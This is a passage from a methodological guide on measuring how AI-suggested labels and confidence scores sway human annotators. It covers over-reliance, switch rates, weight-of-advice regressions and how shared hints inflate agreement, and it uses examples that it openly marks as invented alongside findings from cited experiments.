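Exclusion rules matter more here than in most studies. In the study of German tweets, one student who was shown suggestions spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted nearly every suggestion. The researchers removed this student's labels, which is sensible when building a dataset, but accepting hints without reading is an extreme form of the behaviour that a study of influence is meant to measure. Removing such people only from the hinted groups would make the hints look less influential than they are. Researchers measuring influence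 should apply any time-based rule equally to every group and also report the results with nobody excluded.

The annotation software should save a separate record for every judgement, with:

- anonymous codes for the annotator and the item, and the annotator's group
- the item's position in the sequence, and how many hints the annotator had already seen
- the label and score on the screen, exactly as they appeared
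- the model's true score, how it was calculated, and the version of the model and prompt
- whether the researchers planted or altered the hint
- the first answer, every later change, and the time of each
- any request to see a hint

It is worth testing this record on a few annotators before the study begins. The software that Beck and colleagues used showed the tables in random order but did not save the order each worker saw, so they couldn't check whether workers missed more errors towards the end.

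## Calculating how far the hint moved the answers

The same answers can make a hint look harmless or harmful, depending on how its effect is calculated. Suppose a model labels 100 comments "toxic" or "not toxic" and gets 70 right. Three groups of annotators label the same comments. The first group sees no hint, the second sees the model's label, and the third sees the label with its confidence score. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

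| | Blind | Label | Label and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 70 comments with a right hint | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the 30 comments with a wrong hint | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| Overall accuracy | 73.5% | 76% | 76.5% |
| Agreement with the model | 61.5% | 73% | 79.5% |

Adding the score to the label raised overall accuracy by half a point, the net result of two larger changes. Accuracy rose by five points where the hint was right, which added 3.5 correct labels per 100 items in the full set, and fell by ten points where it was wrong, which removed 3.

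The net effect of showing the score depends on how often the model is right. If annotators reacted the same way, adding the score would raise their accuracy by 3.5 points with a model that was right 90% of the time, leave it unchanged at two thirds, and lower it by 2.5 points at 50%. If a project reports accuracy separately for right and wrong hints, others can redo this calculation for their own model, though annotators may react differently to a model that errs more or less often.

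### Agreement with the model

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{final answers that match the model's}}{\text{all final answers}}$$

This needs only the final labels and the model's labels, so anyone can calculate it for a finished dataset. But *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that some of the matches would have happened anyway. In the example, the blind group agrees with the model on 61.5% of comments. Subtracting that baseline from the other groups' agreement rates leaves an influence of 11.5 percentage points for showing the label alone and 18 for showing the label and score.

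A perfect annotator would agree with the model on 70% of comments, because the model is right on 70 of the 100. The group that saw the score agrees on 79.5%, so it must share some of the model's mistakes. Agreement below 70% wouldn't rule out shared mistakes, since annotators can copy some errors and reject some correct labels.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) shows how much people can agree with a system before seeing its advice. In that experiment, 249 people answered four-option logic questions, saw advice from a system that was right two thirds of the time, and could then change their answers. Their final answers matched the advice 66.5% of the time. When their first answer differed from the advice, they switched to the advised answer 45.3% of the time. If nobody abandoned an answer that already matched, these averages imply that people's first answers matched the advice on roughly 39%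 of questions.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance needs a blind group and trusted labels:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong hints that hinted annotators repeat}}{\text{wrong hints they see}} - \text{blind rate of the same errors}$$

In the example, blind annotators give the same wrong label as the model on 30% of the comments it mislabels. The rate is 45% when annotators see the model's label and 55% when they see both its label and score, so over-reliance is 15 and 25 percentage points, respectively.

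Under-reliance is the share of correct hints where annotators still answer wrongly. It is 15% with the label and 10% with the score. The blind group answers wrongly on 25% of the same comments.

Many studies leave out the blind baseline. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on when people rely on AI advice, 13 of which reported over-reliance. Under the traditional definition it describes, someone who is wrong at first, sees wrong advice and stays wrong counts as over-relying. By that definition, the blind group in the example would count as over-relying 30% of the time, even though it never saw the model's advice.

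The missing baseline matters less when comparing two displays, because both groups would have made about the same errors unaided. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) had 94 crowd workers predict incomes with a model's advice, with or without its confidence. Showing the confidence lowered over-reliance and raised under-reliance, with no significant change in accuracy. This is the opposite of the invented example, and workers seem to have become less willing to follow the model overall. But the model was wrong on only five of the 20 profiles, so each person's over-reliance figure is based on five answers.

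For tasks with more than two labels, the project should count only answers that repeat the model's wrong label. Ma and colleagues' formula counts any wrong answer on an item the model got wrong. With two labels, both methods give the same count, but with 21, the formula would also count mistakes unrelated to the hint.

A measure that covers only wrong hints can give high scores to people who ignore the model. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), accuracy fell from 51.2% unaided to 34.0% with misleading advice in an art task for non-experts, and from 51.0% to 43.9% in a dermatology task for professionals. In the art task, people who did better against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct (a correlation of −0.42).

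### The switch rate

$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\text{changes to the model's answer}}{\text{first answers that differed from the model's}}$$

A project can calculate how far the hint moved the answers only if annotators answer before they see it. Suppose the annotators in the example had done so, their final accuracy had been the same, and nobody had changed an answer that matched the model's. On average, 38.5 out of 100 first answers would have differed from the model's. The model would have been right in 17.5 of those cases and the annotator in the other 21.

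| | Label | Label and score |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 30% | 47% |
| Switched when the model was right | 40% | 60% |
| Kept their answer when the model was wrong | 79% | 64% |

Researchers often call the measures in the last two rows relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Whether a higher switch rate is good or bad depends on which answers people give up. In *Knowing About Knowing*, people who had underestimated their own scores switched about as often as people who had judged their scores correctly (50% and 53%). But the underestimators more often kept a right answer when the advice was wrong (67% against 41%), and their final accuracy was higher (72% against 61%).

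Those percentages come from a round of six questions, with wrong advice on only two. One person's self-reliance could therefore be calculated from a single answer, or be undefined if both first answers were wrong. Pooling many people's answers or using a regression is safer than averaging such fractions.

The switch rate also leaves out every item on which the annotator's first answer matched the model's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance in those cases. A hint might still matter there, for instance by stopping an annotator from noticing a mistake on a second look.

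### Switching too often, or on the wrong items

An annotator can lose accuracy by switching to the model's answer too often or too rarely, or by switching on the wrong items. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these losses by comparing people with two ideal decision-makers. Both choose between the person's own answer and the model's, but the second has to switch exactly as often as the people did.

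In the example, a chooser who always knew which answer was right would reach 91% accuracy, because the annotator and the model are both wrong on nine comments.

| | Label | Label and score |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy | 91% | 91% |
| Best possible with the group's switch rate | 85% | 90.5% |
| Actual accuracy | 76% | 76.5% |
| Lost by switching too much or too little | 6 points | 0.5 points |
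| Lost by switching on the wrong items | 9 points | 14 points |

Showing the score brings the switch rate close to the ideal chooser's 45%, but accuracy hardly changes because so many of the extra switches are to wrong labels. Someone who judged the display only by its switch rate would wrongly conclude that it had nearly solved the problem.

No real annotator could match that chooser. In this example, the model is right in only 45% of the disagreements, so someone who knew only the two answers and how accurate each side usually is would never switch. By that standard, both groups switch too much. To address this, Guo and colleagues also calculate a stricter benchmark by grouping similar cases and checking on held-out data that the groups are not too fine.

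In a reanalysis of an earlier experiment with law-school admission questions, people followed the model too often, but this accounted for little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from accepting the model's answers on the wrong questions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) similarly reports that richer displays changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Telling annotators to trust the model less would not fix the problem in either study.

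### Numerical labels

Some projects ask for a number, such as the severity of an insult from 0 to 100. The usual measure is then the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{hint} - \text{first}}$$

An annotator who first answers 40, sees a hint of 70 and settles on 55 has moved half the distance to the hint, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the annotator kept the first answer, and 1 means they adopted the hint.

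The ratio is unstable when the first answer is close to the hint. Someone who goes from 69 to 72 after seeing 70 gets a weight of 3, and if the first answer equals the hint, the weight is undefined. Researchers often cut values off at 0 and 1, which hides people who overshoot or move away from the hint. An average can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 could come from annotators who all move halfway or from a group in which half copy the hint and half ignore it.

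The average weight also depends on the items. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes earlier experiments in which people gave less weight to advice that lay further from their own estimate. If annotators and the model are far apart on a set of comments, the average weight may therefore be low even if the hints move the labels by many points, so the movement in points is worth reporting as well.

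*Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) recommends replacing these ratios with a regression that predicts the final answer from the first answer and the hint. The coefficient on the hint is its weight, and no single answer can make it extremely large.

There is nothing irrational about a weight of 0.5. If the annotator and the model have independent errors that average out to zero, the most accurate combination gives the hint a weight of

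$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_m$ are the typical sizes of the annotator's and the model's errors. With typical errors of 15 points for the annotator and 10 for the model, the best weight is 0.69. An annotator who moved only halfway would be using the hint too little.

### When an annotator should follow the model

Every measure of over-reliance above counts following a wrong hint as a fault, but the annotator doesn't know that the hint is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and gets advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is sensible even in the rare cases when it is wrong. The paper proposes judging reliance by whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, rather than by whether it was right in that case.

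For a two-label task, a confidence score makes that judgement a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an annotator with accuracy $p$ disagrees with a model whose calibrated confidence is $c$. If the two labels are equally common and the errors are independent, the odds that the model is right are

$$\frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Take 1,000 comments with a score of 90% and an annotator who is right 70% of the time. The model is right on 900, and the annotator disagrees with it on 30% of those, or 270. The model is wrong on 100, and the annotator disagrees on 70% of those, or 70. So the model is right in 270 of the 340 disagreements.

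| Confidence score | Chance that the model is right in a disagreement, if the annotator's accuracy is 70% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 39% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 95% | 89% |

This annotator would get the most labels right by switching whenever the score is above 70% and never when it is below. The 79% is the chance of being right after switching, not the share of cases in which to switch. Real annotators are more confident in some answers than others, so a switch rate between 0 and 100% can still be reasonable.

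If the screen shows 90% confidence for answers that are right only 60% of the time, the annotator will follow the model in disagreements where the model has a 39% chance of being right. There would be 460 such disagreements per 1,000 comments. Following the model gets 180 of them right, 100 fewer than the 280 the annotator would get right by keeping the first answer. The displayed score causes these 100 additional errors, even though the annotator acted reasonably.

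*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) uses a more general version, with a separate error rate for each true label. Suppose an annotator recognises 60% of toxic comments and 90% of harmless ones. If the model says "toxic, 80%" and the annotator says "not toxic", the odds that the model is right are $4 \times 0.4/0.9$, a 64% chance, so the annotator should accept its answer. If the model says "not toxic, 80%" and the annotator says "toxic", the odds are $4 \times 0.1/0.6$, a 40% chance, so the annotator should reject it.

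On two sets of images, Kerrigan and colleagues found that combining people's and models' answers in this way by computer produced fewer errors than using either alone. On one set, people were wrong on 4.6% of images, the models on 6.1% and the combination on 2.9%. So a model can add useful information even when it is less accurate than the annotators.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the model's errors and the annotators' errors are independent. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) proves that the combined probability is calibrated if the model is calibrated and the person's error rates for each true label do not vary with the model's output. In practice, comments that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. A project with blind labels can avoid the assumption by measuring, within each band of scores, the annotators' accuracy where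 the model is right ($p_r$) and where it is wrong ($p_w$), and then replacing $(1-p)/p$ with $(1-p_r)/p_w$.

### Is it anchoring?

Collins objects to the word "anchoring" partly because an anchor can be a sensible place to start. Someone valuing a four-bedroom house might begin with the price of the three-bedroom house next door. A model's answer is more like that price than like the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. Whether people give the answer too much weight depends on what they have reason to believe about the model.

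Collins thinks people more often give models too little weight than too much. He cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. He also reanalysed a forecasting experiment in which people who could override some of a model's forecasts made the forecasts less accurate. This is a good reason not to infer anchoring from a switch rate or from a drop in accuracy on wrong hints.

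Researchers can choose the displayed confidence score at random, so that it carries no information about whether the model's label is correct. If annotators then follow the label 40% of the time when the screen shows 60% and 55% of the time when it shows 95%, the higher score caused the increase of 15 percentage points, however good the model's real scores are.

That still doesn't prove bias, because an annotator who believes the scores should follow a 95% label more readily than a 60% one. The wheel was convincing because participants had reason to think its numbers were random. An annotation study can come closer to that by telling annotators that the scores on certain items are random, then checking whether they still follow high-scored labels more often. Or it can show scores that are known to be wrong and state the real accuracy in the instructions. If annotators have read that labels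 marked 60% and labels marked 95% are both right three times in four, the scores give them no good reason to prefer the 95% labels.

Without such a test, a project can report influence, over-reliance and any departure from the rule above, but it should not describe these results as "anchoring".

### A regression for the effect of the score

When researchers have varied the displayed score at random, a regression can use all the answers at once. Let $F_{ij}$ be 1 if annotator $i$ gives the model's label to item $j$, and 0 otherwise. A standard model is

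$$\log\frac{\Pr(F_{ij}=1)}{1-\Pr(F_{ij}=1)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_{ij} + u_i + v_j$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the displayed score in units of ten percentage points, $u_i$ accounts for differences in how readily annotators follow the model, and $v_j$ accounts for differences in how easy the model's label is to accept from item to item. The slope $\beta_1$ is the effect of a ten-point increase in the displayed score.

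If the slope is 0.3, each extra ten points of displayed confidence multiplies the odds that an annotator follows the hint by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. An annotator who has a 50% chance of following the hint on an item when the displayed confidence is 60% would have about a 57% chance if it were 70%, and a 74% chance if it were 95%. The same slope makes less difference when following is already likely, so ten more points would raise a 90% chance only to about 92%. Most readers will understand a result better in percentage points than as a slope.

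The slope has this meaning only if the same item appears with different scores. If each item always appears with the same score, the regression can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the item's easiness, even with the item term $v_j$.

It is often worth letting the slope vary in three ways. If some annotators respond strongly to scores and others ignore them, a slope that varies by annotator keeps the result from looking more certain than it is. Separate slopes for right and wrong hints show whether a high score is especially persuasive when the model is wrong. Separate slopes for "toxic" and "not toxic" show whether the score moves answers in only one direction.

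The previous item can also affect an answer. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) predicted each crowd label from the worker's previous label, controlling for an expert's label. When workers judged which of two events came first, giving one label lowered the odds of giving it again on the next item by about 40%, excluding workers who gave the same label throughout. When workers rated translations, their scores shifted towards the previous score.

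All the translation raters in a batch saw the sentences in the same order, so averaging their scores did not remove the effect of the previous translation. With a single rater, sentences that followed a good translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. The difference was still 0.12 when the scores of 15 raters were averaged. A study of hints should give each annotator a different random order, and can add the previous label to the regression.

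### Pathologists and tumour cells

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these measures to expert work. In the study, 28 people, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen, along with explanations and marked cells. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI gave no confidence score, so the study concerns the influence of the suggested percentage itself.

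The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, reducing their mean distance from the true percentage from about 14.4 points to 12.0. To analyse automation bias, the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the truth, because one kind of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. Experts moved across the 25% threshold to the AI's side in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, which corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38.

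Rosbach and colleagues report an automation-bias rate of 7%, which is the 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 estimates. Many of those estimates could not have produced a harmful change, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If the expert had been right and the AI wrong in 190 cases, for example, the rate among those would be 20%. Some of the 38 changes might also have happened without the AI, since an expert whose first estimate was 27% could easily give 23% two weeks later.

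To measure the shift towards the AI, the researchers used a regression that predicts the expert's final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts apparently gave bad advice less weight but did not ignore it.

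These weights probably overstate the influence. A careful second estimate and a good AI's estimate would both tend to be near the truth, so they would be related even if the experts never saw the AI's number. If the AI were perfect and the experts' errors on the two occasions were unrelated, the regression would give the AI's estimate a weight of 1 even if it were hidden. The split between good and bad advice has the same flaw, because the researchers used the truth to make it. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how much of the weight came from seeing the AI's estimate.

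Time pressure did not affect the number of harmful changes, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. The average error of these changes was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, but the researchers did not test this difference because there were so few cases. The AI's weight in the regression rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

A second index of reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure (p = .017). It divides the size of the expert's change by that change plus the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. The index ignores direction, so an expert who starts at 40, sees an AI estimate of 70 and moves down to 25 scores 0.25, the same as one who moves a quarter of the way towards the AI. Any random change between the two rounds also raises the index above zero. The experts' unaided estimates were less accurate under time pressure, so some of the apparent increase in reliance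 may come from hurried experts answering less consistently.

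## Reading agreement when annotators saw the same hint

Many finished datasets contain neither blind labels nor first answers, so nobody can calculate over-reliance or a switch rate from them. They usually do include a figure for how well the annotators agreed, and readers take a high figure as a sign of reliable labels. This is reasonable when the labels are blind, because if two people label the same comments separately and match more often than chance would produce, something led them both to the same labels, most likely the comments themselves.

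Agreement between blind annotators can even reveal how accurate they are. Suppose two labels are equally common, and each annotator is right with probability $p$, with independent errors. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. They would agree half the time by chance, and subtracting that gives

$$\kappa = (2p-1)^2$$

So a kappa of 0.25 corresponds to 75% accuracy, and 0.49 to 85%.

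According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), combining annotators' answers by majority vote works if the individuals are right more often than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. Annotators who don't see a hint can also make correlated errors, for instance if they all misread the same guideline. Showing everyone the same hint gives them another reason to make the same mistake.

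### What copying does to kappa

Suppose each annotator and the model are right on 75% of comments, with independent errors. Each annotator copies the model's hint with probability $a$ and otherwise ignores it. Copying doesn't change an annotator's accuracy, because the hint is also right 75% of the time.

It does change agreement. Two annotators both copy with probability $a^2$, and then they always agree. In every other case, at least one of them is using their own judgement, so they agree as often as two blind annotators would, which is $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. Overall, the share of comments on which they agree is

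$$p_o = a^2 + 0.625(1 - a^2) = 0.625 + 0.375a^2$$

Each annotator still uses each label half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5, and

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - 0.5}{0.5} = 0.25 + 0.75a^2$$

If annotators copy the hint 60% of the time, kappa is 0.52. A reader who assumed the annotators hadn't seen the hint would infer that each was right about 86% of the time, but the true figure is still 75%.

### Five votes that carry the information of two

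The majority label gets worse. If each of five annotators is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$M(p) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

For blind annotators, the majority's accuracy is $M(0.75)$, or 89.6%. Suppose instead that annotators copy the hint 60% of the time. When the hint is right, each annotator is right with probability $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.9$, and the majority is right 99.1% of the time. When the hint is wrong, an annotator is right only by ignoring it and judging correctly, which has probability $0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.3$, and the majority is right 16.3% of the time. Since the hint is right on three quarters of the comments, the majority's overall accuracy is $0.75 \times 0.991 + 0.25 \times 0.163$, or 78.4%.

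| Share of hints copied | Kappa | One annotator's accuracy | Accuracy of the majority of five | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 75% | 89.6% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 75% | 87.7% | 4.3 |
| 40% | 0.37 | 75% | 83.2% | 3.0 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 75% | 78.4% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 75% | 75.6% | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 75% | 75.0% | 1.0 |

The last column shows how many independent votes would carry about as much information as the five. For $n$ votes whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$, it is

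$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The denominator has the same form as the factor used earlier to calculate how many annotators a study needs. In this example $\rho$ equals $a^2$, because two annotators' errors match perfectly when both copy and are unrelated otherwise. With 60% copying, $\rho$ is 0.36, and five votes are worth $5/2.44$, or about two independent votes.

Panels of language models lose information in the same way. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten model-based judges (five small open models, each with two prompts) choose the better of two answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided as much information as about 3.5 independent judges. Three much more accurate judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only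 1.4 independent judges. A project that shows a hint only when several leading models agree on it should therefore not count their agreement as several separate confirmations. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number of independent judges doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, so it is worth calculating both.

Hiring more annotators doesn't solve the problem. With 60% copying, the majority is right 78.3% of the time with three annotators, 78.4% with five and 77.4% with nine. As the group grows, its accuracy falls towards 75%, because a very large group nearly always votes for the hint. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, a very large group gets wrong exactly those cases in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. Here, annotators given a wrong hint are more likely to be wrong than right once they copy more than a third of the time. If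 they copy less than that, the majority's accuracy still approaches 100% as the group grows, though slowly.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than individual annotators when no model is involved. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individual students missed 51% of them, because people tend to overlook rare things. The majority vote of seven students missed even more, and the miss rate rose with group size.

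Copying also makes unanimous labels less trustworthy. In the example, five blind annotators are unanimous on 24% of comments, and about one in 240 of those labels is wrong. With 60% copying, they are unanimous on 49%, and about one in 12 is wrong. The effect grows quickly with the number of voters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a simulation of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong on about five items in 100 million. If their errors are moderately correlated, that rises to about five in 10,000. A project that sends only split votes to an expert will miss every unanimous error.

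### Agreement as a quality check

Real annotators copy the hint at different rates. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, crowd workers who liked AI more left more of its mistakes uncorrected. If annotator $i$ copies with probability $a_i$ and annotator $j$ with probability $a_j$, the kappa between them is $0.25 + 0.75a_ia_j$. Kappa is 0.86 for two people who each copy 90% of the time and 0.32 for two who each copy 30% of the time, even though all four are right on 75% of comments.

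Many projects drop annotators who often disagree with the rest. Suppose half the annotators copy the hint 90% of the time and half copy it 30% of the time. A frequent copier's average kappa with the others is about 0.66, and an infrequent copier's is about 0.39. The project would drop the infrequent copiers, whose labels add the most information beyond the model's, and kappa would rise again after they left. Checking annotators against trusted labels, including some for items where the hint is wrong, avoids this mistake.

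### When higher agreement is a real gain

If the model is much more accurate than the annotators, copying it improves the labels. Suppose the model in the example is right 95% of the time and everything else stays the same. Each annotator's accuracy rises from 75% to 87%, kappa rises to 0.62, and the majority vote of five annotators is right 95% of the time, up from 89.6%.

A model that is right more than 75% of the time improves the individual labels, but with 60% copying, it has to be right nearly 89% of the time to improve the majority label of five annotators. Even with the 95% model, the majority label is no more accurate than the model alone, so the project pays five annotators without gaining accuracy.

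Hints can also correct slips. An annotator who pressed the wrong button or overlooked a word may notice the mistake when the hint prompts a second look. Unlike copying, this produces the label the annotator would have given on a careful reading. If hints raise accuracy from 85% to 93% in this way, and the remaining errors are still independent, kappa rises from 0.49 to 0.74 and the accuracy of a five-annotator majority vote rises from 97.3% to 99.7%.

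He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, found a real gain in a hospital experiment. Medical trainees with little experience of reading scans judged whether each of 30 lung scans showed cancer. One group of 84 worked alone, and another 84 saw an AI's estimated probability of cancer, an outline of the suspicious area and some measurements. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

| | Without AI | With AI |
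|---|---|---|
| One trainee's accuracy | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Majority of three, if errors were independent | 75.6% | 84.9% |
| Majority of three, actual | 70.5% | 82.6% |
| Lost because trainees made the same errors | 5.1 points | 2.3 points |

The shared hint made the trainees' errors coincide less, the opposite of what happens in the copying example. That example assumed that blind annotators make independent errors. These trainees didn't, presumably because they all found the same scans hard, and the AI probably helped on many of those. When the AI was wrong, trainees disagreed with it 67% of the time, so its errors rarely became shared ones. This figure comes from only five scans.

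A third group had the AI's help during a training workshop but not while judging the 30 scans. These trainees were slightly more accurate than those who never had that help (71.0%), but they lost more to shared errors (6.4 points). Annotators who learn a task from a model's worked examples may make similar mistakes later, even when they label without a hint. The AI's display combined several kinds of help, so the experiment can't show how much the probability itself contributed.

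### How suggestions changed the agreement in Schroeder's experiment

The best evidence from a real annotation task comes from the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues on community conversations. The annotators saw suggested tags but no confidence scores. The published version by Schroeder and colleagues gives 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations, which matches seven groups of 50 people labelling 20 excerpts each. (The figure of 410 annotators comes from the preprint.)

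In the main part of the experiment, 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination could each receive any of 20 tags. One group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw GPT-4's tags, either as a line of text, as a line of text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the answer buttons. The researchers then calculated what share of GPT-4's tags each excerpt's five annotators had also chosen:

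| Annotators who chose the tag | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three displays. The 38% comes from the highlighted buttons, where an annotator could accept a tag by leaving it alone. These figures measure agreement only on the tags GPT-4 suggested, not on other tags or on leaving a tag out.

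Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to score GPT-4, counting a tag as correct if at least three of the five annotators had chosen it. Their measure, F1, combines two others. Precision is the share of the model's tags that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct tags that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

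Suppose GPT-4 gives a tag to 50 excerpts and blind annotators give it to 40, with 20 excerpts in common. Precision is 40%, recall is 50%, and F1 is 0.44. If annotators who see GPT-4's suggestions give the tag to 50 excerpts, 40 of them in common with GPT-4, F1 rises to 0.80, although GPT-4's answers are the same.

The real change was almost as large. GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 against the blind labels to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its tags as text. The researchers repeated this with the open model Llama 3.1, whose F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 on labels it had influenced. The increase varied a lot between tags. GPT-4's F1 for "Health Education & Support" rose from 0.20 to 0.76, while its F1 for discussion of life after the pandemic stayed at 0.81.

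The suggestions also changed what the dataset implied about the community. Blind annotators gave the tag for basing vaccine decisions on data to four of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest personal motivation. Annotators who saw GPT-4's tags as text gave it to 19, and it tied for second.

These results don't prove that the hinted labels were worse. Blind annotators agreed only weakly to moderately on this task, so their majority labels must contain errors, and the F1 of 0.47 may understate GPT-4's performance. There is also no evidence that the hinted labels were better. Schroeder and colleagues point out that a researcher who treats the higher agreement as a good sign must believe that the model's reading of each tag is more correct than people's. Community workers wrote the tags and applied them to the conversations, so one way to test which labels are better would be to compare both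 sets with theirs.

### Other studies of suggested labels

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first experiments of this kind with a large language model. Four policy experts assigned 20 topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Kappa between each expert and GPT-4 averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them.

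The experiment didn't measure whether suggestions raise agreement between annotators, though people often cite such results as evidence that they do. Two experts labelled each transcript, one with suggestions and one without, so no two experts saw the same hint. An earlier stage better shows how suggestions narrow people's answers. Two experts who devised topics without help produced a combined list of 27, while two who started from GPT-4's list ended with 12. The final list of 20, which all four experts agreed on, included five topics that GPT-4 had missed entirely, such as policing and surveillance.

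Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, compared annotators with each other. They had people label social media comments about the housing market for how concerned the writer was, what affects affordability, and what the writer thought was making things better or worse. The same annotators worked alone in the first round and corrected a language model's labels in the second. They agreed much more in the second round, and they used the labels in different proportions and combinations. The model's own labels did not shift in a similar way, so differences between the comments in the two rounds are unlikely to explain the change.

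Practice is another possible explanation, because the round with suggestions came second. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared people's labels for techniques of social influence before and after a long period of annotation, without any model's suggestions. The annotators got faster, but their agreement hardly changed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle more than two annotators, went from 0.319 to 0.327. The task was different, but the result makes it less likely that practice caused the large increase in the housing study.

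In a third study, *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) found higher agreement among annotators who saw a model's suggestions and concluded that the increase was harmless. They had 18 volunteers divide videos into segments and mark each segment as normal or abnormal. Six people labelled each video, three of them with the model's suggested segments. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.62 without suggestions and 0.67 with them. The two groups matched the consensus about equally well (0.63 and 0.64), which the researchers took as proof that the suggestions had reduced random variation without distorting anyone's judgement.

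But the consensus came from all six people, including the three who saw the suggestions. If the suggestions changed those three people's labels, that change also shifted the consensus, so the assisted group would still appear to match it. A fairer test would compare each person with a consensus of unassisted annotators only, leaving out that person's own labels. The later version of the paper, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* by Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, makes only the more cautious claim that the study observed no large overall shift away from the consensus.

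### When disagreement is part of the data

In many annotation tasks, unlike the copying example, annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. Frenda et al., in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, survey research that records and models annotators' different points of view. They note that people disagree systematically even on tasks that look objective. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that language models used in place of annotators on topics such as hate speech tend to agree more than people do, and that treating this as an improvement may lose valuable differences of opinion.

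A shared hint shrinks these differences. If annotators copy the hint with probability $a$, the gap between two groups is multiplied by $1 - a$. Suppose 60% of one group and 20% of another would call a comment toxic without a hint, and everyone sees the hint "toxic" and copies it 60% of the time. The shares become $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.6$, or 84%, and $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2$, or 68%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 16. If the project records only each group's majority label, the difference disappears, because both groups now appear to call the comment toxic even though most of the second group would not have done so without the hint.

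Someone who knew the copying rate could work backwards to the original shares, but the rate probably differs between people, comments and confidence scores, so the correction would be little better than a guess. Collecting blind labels is the only dependable way to keep the information.

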